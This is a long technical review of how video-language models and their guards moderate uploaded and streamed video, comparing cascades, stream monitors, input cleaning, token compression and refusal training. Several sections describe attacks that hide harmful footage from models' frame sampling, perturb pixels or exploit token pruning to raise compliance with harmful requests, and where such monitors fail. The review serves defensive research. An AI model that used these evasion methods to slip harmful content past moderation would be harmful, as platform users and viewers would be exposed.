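The cascade explains little of the lead in accuracy. Ordinary training on SafeWatch's data was enough to raise Qwen3-VL-2B from 38.4% to 65.6%, well above GPT-5.4, which had no training on the benchmark's categories. These academic results use a benchmark that others can use too, so they are easier to check than ByteDance's figures. But SafeLens's own developers ran the comparison, and results on 535 short generated clips are weak evidence of how the system would perform on a platform's uploads.

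### Whether written reasoning earns its cost

Nahin and colleagues also tested the two parts of SafeLens separately. The probe alone had an average accuracy of 73.1% on the generated clips. Writing out the reasoning for every clip raised this to 76.7% and took about 125 times as long. On the real validation videos, reasoning did not improve accuracy (81.9%, against 82.0% for the probe).

Even the gain in the seven-class average on generated clips came almost entirely from misinformation, where accuracy rose from 52% to 78%. Accuracy on abuse also rose, but more false alarms on safe clips largely offset that gain. The probe wrongly flagged 12.4% of safe clips, compared with 20.5% for the complete system. In the example of 10,000 uploads, the probe alone would raise about 800 fewer false alarms, so a platform might reasonably prefer to skip the reasoning and use only the probe.

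The reasoning also relies heavily on the probe. When the model reasoned from the frames alone, its accuracy was 69.7%, lower than the probe's. Adding captions raised it to 71.3%, and adding the probe's probabilities instead raised it to 75.4%. The reasoning step is therefore not an independent check. When the probe gives the wrong class a higher probability, the model that is supposed to correct the mistake receives that misleading probability as input.

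In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about text and images. Na built ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that gives a harm score without generating any text, and compared it with a 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL, which writes about 238 tokens before each verdict. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while GuardReasoner-VL took about 10 seconds.

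| What the guard judged | ResponseGuard (F1) | Reasoning guard (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from an AI system | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| Requests from users | 75.9 | 78.7 |

Reasoning seems to have helped with requests, where the guard must infer the user's intent. Most of that advantage came from two sets of images, and Na suspects that both guards have trouble recognising what the images show. When Na had the reasoning guard write its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. Na takes this as a sign that the verdict is largely fixed before the guard starts writing. But sound reasoning would also lead to the same verdict every time, so stability alone doesn't show that the reasoning is useless.

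The comparison isn't a controlled test, because the guards also differ in size, base model and training method. It also contains no video, so it applies to video only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for order-dependent harm, where a guard may have to connect several events before it can judge them. SafeLens's results are also weak evidence about such harm, because its benchmark doesn't test for it specifically. OmniGuard's training suggests that learning to write explanations may improve a guard's verdicts even if it never writes one in use.

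A cascade also depends on how well a guard's scores reflect its chance of being wrong. In Na's tests, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were practically 0 or 1. Adjusting a threshold on such scores gives an operator little control, and when Na allowed only 1% false alarms, the guard's recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level. ResponseGuard's scores were spread out and matched its accuracy well. Setting aside the half of cases it was least confident about reduced its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%.

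These figures imply an error rate of almost 29% on the cases it set aside. Sending them to a second check helps only if that check does better on these hard cases, so a developer should measure its accuracy on them separately. An average over all videos would mostly reflect easy cases that the second check would never receive.

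## Monitoring video while it is being streamed

A platform can hold back an uploaded file until a cascade has finished checking it, but viewers of a live stream see each part moments after it is created. Checking the finished file can only stop people from watching the recording. A stream monitor therefore has to judge each new part using only what has arrived so far.

### Counting what viewers have already seen

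Two monitors can both catch every harmful stream, one after half a second and the other after a minute. Their recall is the same, but their viewers see very different amounts of harm. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, therefore measure a defence by its exposure, the number of harmful frames a viewer has seen before the defence acts. For a stream that arrives in N chunks, the exposure is

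E = Σ h_t, summed from t = ν to t = min(τ − 1, N)

Here h_t is the number of harmful frames in chunk t, ν is the first harmful chunk (the onset), and τ is the chunk at which the defence stops the stream. If the defence never stops the stream, τ is N + 1 and the sum runs to the last chunk.

Suppose a stream has seven chunks and the last five contain 8, 12, 12, 12 and 12 harmful frames, so the onset is chunk 3. A defence that stops the stream at chunk 5 lets chunks 3 and 4 through, for an exposure of 20 frames. Stopping at chunk 3 gives an exposure of 0, and never stopping gives 56.

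The formula assumes that the defence can withhold each chunk while judging it. If the defence releases chunk 5 before checking it, viewers see that chunk too, and the exposure rises to 32. Like recall, exposure means little without the false alarm rate, which here is the share of harmless streams that the monitor interrupts.

### A small model inside the generator

Cao and colleagues studied video generators that release their output while they are still producing it. Their main test used Self-Forcing, which makes a five-second clip of 81 frames in seven chunks. The first chunk has 9 frames and the others have 12, or three quarters of a second each. The generator first produces a chunk in compressed form, and a decoder then turns it into pixels. A defence can therefore examine a chunk before anyone is able to see it. It works as follows:

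1. When the generator finishes a chunk, the defence takes the internal values from one of its middle layers.
2. A small network, called the scorer here, turns these values into a harm score. This takes 1.8 milliseconds.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the service decodes the chunk and releases it.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the service holds the decoded chunk for about a third of a second while a video-language model examines it.
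5. If that model finds harm, the stream ends. Otherwise the service releases the chunk and the stream continues.

This cascade is like the ones that sort uploads, except that it chooses between parts of a single video. Wrongly flagging a harmless chunk usually causes a short delay and one extra check, so the operator can set the scorer's threshold quite low.

### Setting the threshold from harmless streams

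As with the per-frame checker, the threshold comes from the highest score, or running maximum, of each of n harmless streams. If at most a share α of harmless streams should ever reach the threshold, the rule is to take the

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest

of these maxima, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 streams and a 5% level, 200 × 0.95 is 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest maximum.

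This works because adding a new harmless stream of the same kind to the 199 calibration streams gives 200 maximum scores, and the new stream's maximum is equally likely to hold any rank among them. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten highest, and the chance of that is 10 in 200, or 5%. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or where the video comes from, so it covers both cameras and uploads, provided the new streams resemble the calibration streams, including in length.

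The 5% is also an average over all the sets of calibration streams the operator might have collected, and Cao and colleagues had only one set, of 112 streams. At a 1% level, the rule sets the threshold at the largest of the 112 maximums, and 3.5% of new harmless streams crossed it. The video-language model cleared all of these, so none was interrupted. The rule does not limit how many harmful streams stay below the threshold.

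For their main comparison, the researchers instead chose the threshold by aiming for about five examined frames per harmless stream. This is a loose setting, since even a 20% level led to only 4.3 examined frames.

### The test on 599 streams

The test used 374 prompts for harmful videos and 225 for harmless ones. The exposure figures are averages over all the streams from harmful prompts, including the roughly one-fifth of those streams that showed no harm.

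| Defence | Harmful frames shown | Harmless streams interrupted | Frames examined per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Image moderator, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 0.9% | 11.0 |
| Image moderator, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 1.3% | 80.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |
| Scorer alone, ending any stream it flags | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Scorer, then image detectors | 8.26 | 1.3% | 5.1 |
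| Scorer, then video model | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |
| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 0.9% | 4.8 |

Compared with running the video model on every chunk, the cascade examines a fifteenth as many harmless frames and lets viewers see 1.44 more harmful frames, which last less than a tenth of a second. The differences in interrupted streams are too small to mean much, since one harmless stream is 0.4% of the sample.

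The comparison with random checking exaggerates the cascade's advantage. The two methods examine about the same number of frames in harmless streams, but in streams from harmful prompts the cascade examines 21.7 frames and random checking only 4.3. When random checking examined 21.4 frames of those streams, it left 7.69 harmful frames and had to examine 40.3 frames per harmless stream. The scorer is still clearly better, and on a service where harm is rare, the number of frames checked in harmless streams matters most.

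The image moderators were at a disadvantage because they checked each chunk after its release. Holding each chunk until it had been checked would have lowered the exposure at 16 frames per second from 9.36 to 7.27, but the video model would still have done far better. The video model was also faster, taking 0.32 seconds per chunk compared with about 2.5 seconds for the image moderators.

The scorer becomes more valuable as streams get longer. In streams of 249 frames, a viewer with no defense saw 134 harmful frames. Random checking reduced this to 116, and the cascade reduced it to 8.78 on the same budget. On a second generator, LongLive, the same scorer and threshold cut exposure from 50.99 to 2.40 frames. But both generators build on the same underlying model, so this doesn't show that the scorer would work with an unrelated generator.

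A text filter that read only the prompts reduced exposure to zero, better than any of these defences, because the harmful prompts openly named the harmful content. A stream monitor is needed for requests reworded to pass such a filter, and for requests that lead to harm without naming it. On 509 streams of the second kind, the cascade reduced exposure from 7.91 frames to 3.26, while an image moderator at 2 frames per second reduced it to 2.08. The scorer had been trained on openly harmful requests, and retraining it on half of the new streams cut its exposure on the other half by just under a third.

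The scorer also reacted too weakly when Cao and colleagues switched a harmless prompt to a harmful one mid-stream. The cascade left 6.63 of 10.93 harmful frames, while running the video model on every chunk left 1.48. They explain that the generator's memory still holds the harmless opening, so the pixels change before the internal values do.

### Checking the harm labels with people

An automatic labeller, which combined several image detectors with the cascade's second-stage video model, was used to identify harmful frames. This gives every defence using that video model an advantage, so the researchers labelled the streams again with SafeWatch. Under SafeWatch's labels, exposure was 28.84 frames with no defence, 21.92 with random checking and 0.66 with the cascade. The defences ranked in the same order under both labellers, although the absolute numbers differed greatly.

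Fifty people, who saw neither the prompts nor the automatic labels, then rated 790 chunks as safe, arguable or harmful. Each chunk received at least three ratings. If arguable chunks count as harmful, people agreed with 96.1% of the labeller's harmful labels, and the labeller flagged 82.8% of the chunks that people considered harmful. If arguable chunks count as safe, these figures become 81.4% and 87.1%.

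The audit included every chunk of 70 streams, so the researchers could recalculate exposure from participants' judgements of when the harm began. Exposure was 48.6 frames without a defence, 39.1 with random checking, 3.1 with the cascade and 1.2 with the video model on every chunk. This is good evidence that the main result isn't an artefact of the automatic labels. The participants saw six still frames per chunk instead of moving video, which may have hidden some quick movements.

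### Order-blind scoring and harmful sequences

Cao and colleagues trained the scorer to score a harmful chunk higher than a shuffled copy of it. It learned to do this 82% of the time, but this didn't reduce exposure. Across three training runs that differed only in random seed, order-aware scorers left 3.17 to 4.36 harmful frames, while scorers that could not read order left 2.22 to 3.62. The 2.35 frames in the table come from an order-aware scorer trained before these runs. That result was lucky, since it falls below the order-aware range, and an operator who repeats the training should expect somewhat higher exposure.

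This is likely because a chunk lasts only three quarters of a second, which is usually too short to show a meaningful sequence. The researchers conclude that the second stage is the one that needs motion information, because replacing the video model with image detectors raised exposure from 2.35 to 8.26 frames. But, as in the comparison of whole-clip guards with image guards, the video model may simply be better at recognising harm.

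The paper calls harmful sequential action the hardest category, which isn't quite right by the number of harmful frames left. When the harm started immediately, the cascade left 3.89 frames of sequential action and 4.39 of disturbing imagery. The defence removed a smaller share of the sequential action frames because there were far fewer to begin with.

| Type of harm | No defence | Cascade, about 5 harmless frames examined | Cascade, about 20 examined | Video model on every chunk |
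|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in single frames | 54.22 | 2.12 (4%) | 1.11 (2%) | 0.97 (2%) |
| Sequential action | 13.95 | 3.27 (23%) | 0.82 (6%) | 0.66 (5%) |

The percentages are the share of harmful frames that still reached viewers. In the cascade that uses less compute, most of these frames get through because the scorer flags sequences late or not at all. The video model catches most of the harmful sequences it receives.

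Even these figures may leave out slower harm, because the video model judges each chunk separately, as the labellers did. If the push on the jetty takes three seconds, it spans several chunks, which the video model never processes together. The generator's internal values retain some information about earlier chunks, so the scorer may have more context than the video model that is supposed to correct it.

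### What changes for cameras and uploads

A camera feed has no prompt or generator state, so the first stage has to work from pixels and sound, and the exposure figures from generated streams apply to live video only by analogy. An upload also lacks both, but it is complete, so a platform can check it before publishing and prevent viewers from seeing any harm the check catches.

*Cerberus* (2025) describes a cascade that monitors camera feeds from their pixels. It learns rules for normal behaviour from sample videos, and an image-text model quickly dismisses footage that fits them. A video-language model then describes the remaining footage so that a second check can confirm or reject the alarm. *ReactVAU* (2026) similarly splits the work between a fast and a slow path, and reports an average delay of 98.3 milliseconds per query on the surveillance videos of UCF-Crime. Because normal footage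 takes the fast path, such an average can understate the delay on the slow path, which determines exposure to harmful video.

Real streams also run much longer than five seconds. The cascade for generated video interrupted one of 225 harmless streams. If that rate held for every five-second segment and errors were independent, it would interrupt 96% of harmless hour-long streams. Correlated errors would lower that figure, but an operator should still calibrate on harmless recordings that are as long as the real streams.

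A live service can gain time by broadcasting with a delay. If the camera records r frames per second, the stop comes L seconds after the onset and the broadcast runs D seconds behind the camera, then

exposure = r × max(0, L − D)

provided that every frame after the onset is harmful. At 30 frames per second, a stop after 12 seconds exposes viewers to 360 harmful frames without a broadcast delay, and to 60 with a delay of ten seconds.

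### Measurements on live input

In TikTok's system, waiting for a clip to finish can account for much of L. *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system cuts each stream into 20-second clips and checks them in two ways. A classifier checks for known types of violation and takes 0.4 seconds per clip on average. A second check compares the clip with earlier violations and takes about 4 seconds.

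If the system waits for each clip to end, harmful content that starts at a random moment plays for another ten seconds on average before the check begins. At 30 frames per second and without a broadcast delay, viewers would see about 312 harmful frames even if the classifier flags the first harmful clip and the stream stops at once. A faster classifier would barely reduce this exposure. Shorter clips would reduce it more, but *MoniTor* (2025) points out that longer segments give a detector more context.

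The classifier finds 67% of violations at 80% precision. A large multimodal model found 71% but was too expensive to run live, so TikTok used it to train the classifier, which found only 57% without that training. For automatic action, TikTok sets the threshold at 90% precision, where recall is 47%, and sends less certain cases to human moderators.

In live experiments, the complete system reduced views of unwanted streams by 6% to 8%. Fewer views should mean less exposure, but Yew and colleagues don't report how much viewers saw before each stream was stopped. The violations they name are mostly rebroadcast films and sports, other copyright infringement and duplicates, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system works on violence or self-harm.

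A monitor can assess a clip before it ends. Kumar (2026), in *Strictly Causal Streaming Video Anomaly Detection with a Theoretically-Grounded State-Space Core*, built a detector that updates its score with every frame. It detected unusual events after an average of 1.6 frames on one camera dataset and 18.4 on another. These datasets show everyday scenes, where an unusual event may be a cyclist on a footpath. Such events are much easier to define than breaches of a platform's rules.

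Hate speech and insults often take more context to detect. *StreamSense* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that judges the stream once per second, using the previous 32 seconds of video, speech and text. A small model makes most of the decisions and calls a video-language model when it is unsure, which happened 27% of the time. If the video-language model is also unsure, the monitor can postpone its decision.

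On recorded videos played as streams, the monitor scored 72.1 on an F1 measure that weights offensive and normal moments equally, compared with 68.5 for the video-language model alone. Without the option to postpone difficult verdicts, the monitor scored only 68.7, so almost all of its advantage came from postponing. The stream keeps running while the monitor postpones, which it can do for up to six seconds in a row (180 frames at 30 frames per second), and the F1 score doesn't count these frames as exposure.

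Live monitors also have to deal with sound, which the study of generated streams left out. In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared giving a TikTok model a transcript of uploads and live streams with giving it the sound itself. Using the sound raised average precision across all levels of recall (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.447 to 0.554 for sexual content, but only from 0.559 to 0.580 for violence. Much of the gain came from retraining the whole model. The researchers ran this test offline and did not measure delay.

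Even after a fast alarm, exposure continues until someone or something stops the stream. In August 2026, the blogger Perez Hilton appeared to harm himself during a TikTok livestream. *TikTok blames 'error' that allowed Perez Hilton livestream* (Wells, 2026) reports that the company blamed a moderator error for the late removal. The stream stayed online for about 15 minutes, according to LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'*. TikTok says its AI system flagged the stream within minutes, but the human reviewer got an error message when trying to remove it. LBC reported that hundreds of copies were still circulating three weeks later. Fingerprint matching could in principle have caught many of them, since the footage was no longer new.

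## Cleaning the frames, and what the model discards afterwards

Input cleaning alters the frames before the model processes them, to try to remove anything an attacker added to mislead it. Unlike the filters, guards and stream monitors described so far, it does not check for harm.

### The threat that cleaning was built for

Write x for a frame and δ for an attacker's change to its pixels. In the attacks that cleaning targets, the model receives x + δ, where δ is too small for a viewer to notice but makes the model misread the frame. A cleaner d should give back roughly the original,

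d(x + δ) ≈ x

without knowing either x or δ. The main methods go about this differently.

| Method | What it does to a frame | Why it can defeat a pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Smooths small differences between neighbouring pixels | The attacker's pattern often consists of such differences |
| Compression | Re-encodes the frame and drops fine detail | The pattern is mostly fine detail |
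| Diffusion-based reconstruction | Adds random noise, then has a generator remove it | The noise drowns the pattern, and the generator rebuilds what real footage usually looks like |
| Patch removal | Finds a region that doesn't fit the rest of the frame and smooths or masks it | Some attackers confine their changes to one patch |
| Random resizing and padding | Shifts and rescales the frame slightly | The pattern may work only at one scale and position |

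Cleaning can work well against this threat. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, used diffusion-based reconstruction to protect two classifiers that name the action in a short clip. VideoPure works in five steps:

1. An encoder turns the clip's 32 frames into a compressed representation.
2. VideoPure moves this representation a few steps towards random noise. It adds the same noise to every frame, so that the clip stays consistent over time.
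3. A text-to-video model removes the noise step by step, which produces seven slightly different versions of the clip.
4. VideoPure pushes each version away from the attacked input while keeping adjacent frames consistent with each other. For this it uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next.
5. The classifier labels all seven versions, and the most common label wins.

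Jiang and colleagues used about 100 clips from each of two collections, all of which the classifiers had labelled correctly. Attacks that changed colour values by at most 4 steps out of 255 cut accuracy to between 4% and 12%. With VideoPure, accuracy averaged 82.3% over six attacks, compared with 70.6% for an earlier diffusion method, DiffPure. JPEG compression hardly helped. VideoPure took 8.5 seconds per clip and DiffPure took 37.8. On unattacked clips, VideoPure lowered accuracy by 2 to 9 points.

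Some of the scores are suspiciously good. On one collection, a classifier protected by VideoPure got 96% of clips right with no attack, 94.1% when the attacker ignored the defence, and 100% when the attacker took it into account. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the simpler attack, so the 100% probably means that this particular attack worked badly. A method written specifically to attack diffusion-based cleaning lowered accuracy to between 63% and 89%, still far better than with no defence.

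### Eleven cleaning methods against harmful footage

VideoPure's tests used videos of everyday actions, not harmful video. In September 2026, Zhu, Song and colleagues tested cleaning methods on videos with hidden harmful content. Their test, DEFTEVAL, combines 11 cleaning methods, five open video-language models, five attacks and three kinds of harm (pornography, crime and violence). Each of the 825 combinations uses 100 videos, with 32 frames sampled from each video.

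Three of the attacks are designed for omission, so that few or no harmful frames are among the 32. The other two are designed for suppression, leaving harmful content in every frame, where a person would notice it, but making it either small or partly transparent.

Zhu and colleagues report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = harmful videos flagged after cleaning / harmful videos the undefended model missed

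The test includes only videos that the undefended model missed, so the recovery rate without cleaning is zero by construction. Suppose a model misses 90 of 100 harmful videos, and cleaning lets it flag 4 of those 90. The recovery rate is 4.4%, and the model now flags at most 14 of the 100 videos. It may flag fewer, because cleaning could make it miss some of the 10 it caught before, which the recovery rate doesn't count.

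The average recovery rate was 4.9% under omission and 3.0% under suppression. Even these low rates may overstate how well cleaning works. The model had answered "no" to every video in the test, so anything that makes its answers less consistent can only raise the score. DEFTEVAL has no harmless videos to show how often cleaning produces a false "yes", and it also counts a bare refusal as a detection.

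Zhu and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation between the 825 combinations each factor explains. The model explains 25.4%, the kind of harm 9.4%, the attack 7.9% and the cleaning method only 3.1%. Their conclusion that the choice of defence is inconsequential is slightly too strong, because the remaining 54.2% includes every effect that depends on a combination of factors, and the cleaning method can matter a great deal in a particular combination. For example, when pornography filled a small region of each frame, the largest model's recovery rate ranged from 5% to 42% depending on the method. But an operator would have to know the attack and the kind of harm in advance to exploit such differences.

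The 42% came from PAD, a patch remover, and it isn't obvious why. A patch remover that worked as intended would delete the harmful region.

### Why cleaning doesn't bring the harm back

Cleaning adds one step to the formula for the pipeline:

y = h(g(d(V_S)), q)

The cleaner d receives only the sampled frames V_S, so it can't restore a frame that the sampler skipped. In DEFTEVAL's omission attacks, the harmful clip typically took up about one of the 32 sampled frames, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the few recoveries to these remaining harmful frames.

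Even a perfect cleaner would fail on frames that do contain the harm, because it removes only the perturbation δ. Real footage of an assault has no δ to remove, so the cleaner would return the frame unchanged and the model would overlook the assault as it did before.

Actual cleaners can weaken the evidence of harm in the frames. Zhu and colleagues used an image encoder to measure how closely the frames matched descriptions of the harm before and after cleaning. The match never improved by more than 1.3%, and under suppression, DiffPure reduced it by 18.0% and VideoPure by 29.3%. DiffPure was still one of the two best methods against suppression, so some of its recoveries may have come from wavering answers and refusals rather than clearer evidence.

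Another problem for VideoPure is that neighbouring sampled frames of a two-minute video are almost four seconds apart. In that time a person may have crossed the room or the film may have cut to another scene, so the optical flow between the frames describes no real movement. VideoPure's average recovery rate was 3.4%, compared with 4.2% for the ten image methods. It did best on pornography (7.3%) and recovered hardly any crime (1.6%) or violence (1.4%), although one might expect a method built for video to help most where movement matters.

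Zhu and colleagues plausibly blame the gaps between frames, but they didn't test VideoPure on consecutive frames. Cleaning all 3,600 frames of the two-minute video in groups of 32 would take 113 runs, or about 16 minutes at the speed Jiang and colleagues report. Even then, cleaning would help only if altered pixels were making the harm hard to recognise.

That is partly true of two of DEFTEVAL's omission attacks, which use slight pixel changes to make a request-guided sampler skip the harmful frames. Cleaning the video before sampling might help. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, found that re-encoding uploads at a lower resolution on arrival cut the success rate of this kind of attack by 48 percentage points. Platforms usually re-encode uploads anyway, so this adds little work, but a lower resolution may blur small captions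 and other details that a moderator needs.

### What token compression loses

To find out where harmful content is lost under suppression, Zhu and colleagues turned off token compression and retested only DiffPure and PAD, the methods that had done best against the two suppression attacks. Recovery rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. The table shows each model's average recovery in the main test and the change, in percentage points, without compression.

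| Model | Recovery in the main test | Change for crime | Change for pornography | Change for violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-32B | 8.2% | +17.0 | +14.8 | +6.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 7.9% | +4.8 | +28.0 | −4.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 2.4% | 0.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 2.0% | +0.2 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.1% | +6.5 | +6.8 | +0.2 |

This is the best direct evidence that compression hides harm from these models, since the frames, the question and the cleaning method stayed the same. But compression explains only part of the failure, because the models still missed 89% of the videos. Zhu and colleagues say the gains occur where their explanation predicts, in models that already pick up some sign of the harm. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, in the last row, fits this poorly because it recovered almost nothing in the main test but gained more on average than the two models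 above it.

Removing compression also makes the LLaVA models process four times as many tokens, because they normally average each 2 × 2 block into one.

Compression can make a model more vulnerable to harmful content. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied still images paired with requests for harmful help. The model complied with 54.0% of these requests when it kept all its tokens. The rate rose to between 59.8% and 63.2% when the researchers removed 75% of the tokens using six methods that keep those that seem most important. Removing tokens at random resulted in a rate of 52.7%.

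They explain the difference by the share of the model's attention that goes to harmful parts of the image,

ρ = S / (S + N)

where S is the attention weight on harmful tokens and N the weight on harmless ones. If S is 4 and N is 16, ρ is 0.2. A method that treats the background as unimportant might cut N to 1, which raises ρ to 0.8. Random removal shrinks S and N about equally and leaves ρ where it was.

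So the method of compression matters as well as the amount. Averaging neighbouring tokens dilutes a small harmful region, while dropping the background can make a harmful object in the foreground stand out more. That extra prominence is bad in a model that has to resist a dangerous request, but could help a moderator, as long as the method doesn't mistake the harmful region for background.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, suggest measuring the effect of compression alone by giving a model the same image with and without compression and counting the cases in which it answers correctly only when it has all the tokens. With images altered to cause such failures, this happened in 20.35% of cases on average, while the full-token model failed on 6.92%. They found similar behaviour in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which are newer than DEFTEVAL's models. A developer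 who tests a model with all its tokens and then deploys a compressed version could therefore miss most of these failures. However, the images weren't harmful, and the questions were about ordinary objects and text.

### What the encoder recognises and the answer leaves out

Some of the loss may happen after compression. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, the 2025 paper behind three of DEFTEVAL's attacks, Cao, Song and colleagues added plainly visible harmful footage to 200 harmless videos, then asked five open models directly whether each video contained violence, crime or pornography. The table gives the share of videos for which the answer was no, averaged over the five models.

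| Where the harm was | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a segment of four seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| In a small region of every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Across every frame, partly transparent | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Sparse sampling can explain only the result in the top row. In the other two cases, making the harm more visible helped less than expected. LLaVA-Video-7B's miss rate fell below 20% for all three kinds of harm only when the harmful region covered a quarter of the picture. Making the transparent footage more opaque made little difference in three of the five models.

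Cao and colleagues then compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its vision encoder, SigLIP, on 100 harmful videos of each kind and 100 harmless ones. Both did well on the harmless videos, but on the harmful ones the encoder alone recognised far more than the complete model reported. The researchers conclude that the language model gives too little weight to what the encoder detects and relies too much on text.

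I find the comparison convincing as evidence that the information reaches the encoder, but it doesn't show what happens to it afterwards. Token compression sits between the encoder and the language model, and DEFTEVAL suggests that some of the loss occurs there. The comparison may also favour the encoder, because researchers usually test an encoder by training a small classifier on its output for the task, and the complete model doesn't get that training. Luan and colleagues' result on speeding and slowing objects does support a loss inside the language model, since they found the right answer in that model's internal values when its reply was wrong.

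The model can also answer "yes" correctly without identifying the crime. When it said there was a crime, Cao and colleagues asked for the time, the place and a description. In the examples they print, it never gave the right time, and it often described a harmless scene from the original footage. It placed one theft at the 59th minute of a video that lasted less than two minutes. A reviewer who relied on such an answer would check the wrong part of the video.

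### How far this applies to newer models

DEFTEVAL tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the newest from early 2025. Each model got one fixed question per kind of harm. No published study seems to have repeated the test on the leading models of 2026, so DEFTEVAL's percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for them.

Omission is probably a smaller problem in newer models when videos are short. Qwen3-VL can take up to 2,048 frames, which leaves few gaps in a video of a minute or two. Request-guided sampling helps models that still have to choose 32 frames. Cao, Song and colleagues tested such samplers, and the best one reduced the miss rate for a four-second harmful segment to an average of 16.7% over six models, including 19% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 14% for InternVL3.5-8B. They had measured rates of around 90% or more with evenly spaced frames, mostly on older models. But they gave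 the sampler a description of the harmful clip to search for, which a moderator rarely has, and the result doesn't hold once an attacker targets the sampler.

Models recognise harm quite well when nobody hides it. *V-DEAL* (2026) tested whether six models understood the harmful intent in 300 generated videos from *Video-SafetyBench*. Their answers at least partly matched the reference explanation in 90% of 1,800 cases. The high miss rates therefore probably don't come from a general inability to recognise harmful scenes.

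The most recent models still miss harm that they have to piece together. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on videos whose parts look harmless separately but convey something harmful together, such as a racist comparison between two scenes. Most of the videos were generated. Twenty participants judged 96% of the sampled harmful silent clips to be harmful when they watched them in full, but only 2.5% when they saw the parts in isolation.

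| Model | Harmful clips detected | Detected when given a list of harm categories | Harmless clips passed without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% | 100% |

The list more than doubled Gemini's detection rate without causing more false alarms, although it added no information about the video. In those extra cases, enough of the harm had survived sampling and compression for the model to detect it, but the model didn't report it until the prompt listed what to look for. Rewording the request can therefore be an easy way to improve detection, and a test with one fixed question can underestimate a model. These results don't come from a test of token compression, and the attacks in DEFTEVAL don't involve this kind of harm.

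### Keeping the right tokens and looking again

Zhu and colleagues call for compression that preserves small and faint details, but they haven't built it. Li and colleagues show how much the choice of tokens could matter. They took images that a model misread only after compression and replaced 7.5% of the kept tokens with discarded ones. Random replacements corrected 17.4% of the errors, while well-chosen ones corrected 42.0%. The researchers used the correct answers to make the better choices, so the result shows what is possible in principle but isn't a usable defence.

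Wang, Lyu and colleagues did build one for still images. Their method finds harmful-looking tokens that get a lot of attention, restores some of the discarded background, and shifts attention towards it. This cut the success of attempts to get harmful help by up to 62%. However, the method lowers ρ in their formula, and a moderator needs to raise it. A moderation service could use the same step to find harmful-looking tokens and then protect them from removal, but nobody appears to have tested that on hidden harm. SafeWatch comes closest, since it keeps the tokens most relevant to each safety policy, but its developers tested it on ordinary harmful videos, not on ones made to exploit compression.

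Zhu and colleagues also propose detecting when sampling or compression has probably discarded something important, and then examining the video again. The closest tested system is the stream monitor by Cao, Ding and colleagues, in which a small scorer decides when to call a video-language model. When allowed to examine about 40 frames per harmless stream, the monitor let viewers see an average of 0.91 harmful frames, as few as when the large model checked every chunk, with half the computation. But the scorer reads the internal values of the model generating the video, which aren't available for uploaded videos.

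For uploads, a second check should use different frames or more tokens per frame, because a model that gets the same compressed input again is likely to repeat its mistake. If a service re-examines 5% of its videos with four times as many visual tokens, its total number of visual tokens rises by only 20%. Choosing the right 5% is harder, because a model that never received the harmful detail may classify the video as harmless with high confidence, which makes its uncertainty a poor guide. The service could use part of the 5% for randomly chosen videos that the model confidently passed, which would at least let it estimate how many harmful videos the model misses.

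## Training the model itself to recognise and refuse

A model can still help a user act on harmful content even when it receives the harmful frames and the content survives compression. To prevent this, developers use refusal training, which trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests.

Video makes this harder because the danger may not be in the words. If a user asks how to break into a parked car, the text alone gives the model reason to refuse. If the user instead shows a clip of a man forcing a car door and asks "How does he do that?", the question is harmless by itself, and the model has to connect it with the footage to recognise the danger.

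### What happens to refusals when a video is added

Sun and colleagues measured the problem with VideoSafetyEval, which contains 11,400 pairs, each made up of a real online video and a text request, in 19 categories of risk. It has three sets of 3,800 pairs: harmful videos with harmful requests, harmless videos with harmful requests, and harmless requests for measuring false refusals. The videos average about 52 seconds. Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the requests and labelled the videos. Human annotators who checked samples agreed with 97.4% of the request labels and 94.8% of the video labels.

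The main measure is the defence success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or answers harmlessly. Sun and colleagues gave 21 models the first set of requests, once with the videos and once without. Their headline figure, a 34.2% loss of safety, is the average over the models of

(D_text − D_video) / D_text

where D_text is the rate without the video and D_video the rate with it. GPT-4o fell from 98.4% to 73.0%, a drop of 25 percentage points and a relative loss of about 26%. Averaging the rates themselves gives a fall from 69.5% to 46.6%, or 23 points. The relative loss ranged from 7% to 79% between models, all from 2025 or earlier, so 34.2% is a poor guide to any particular current model.

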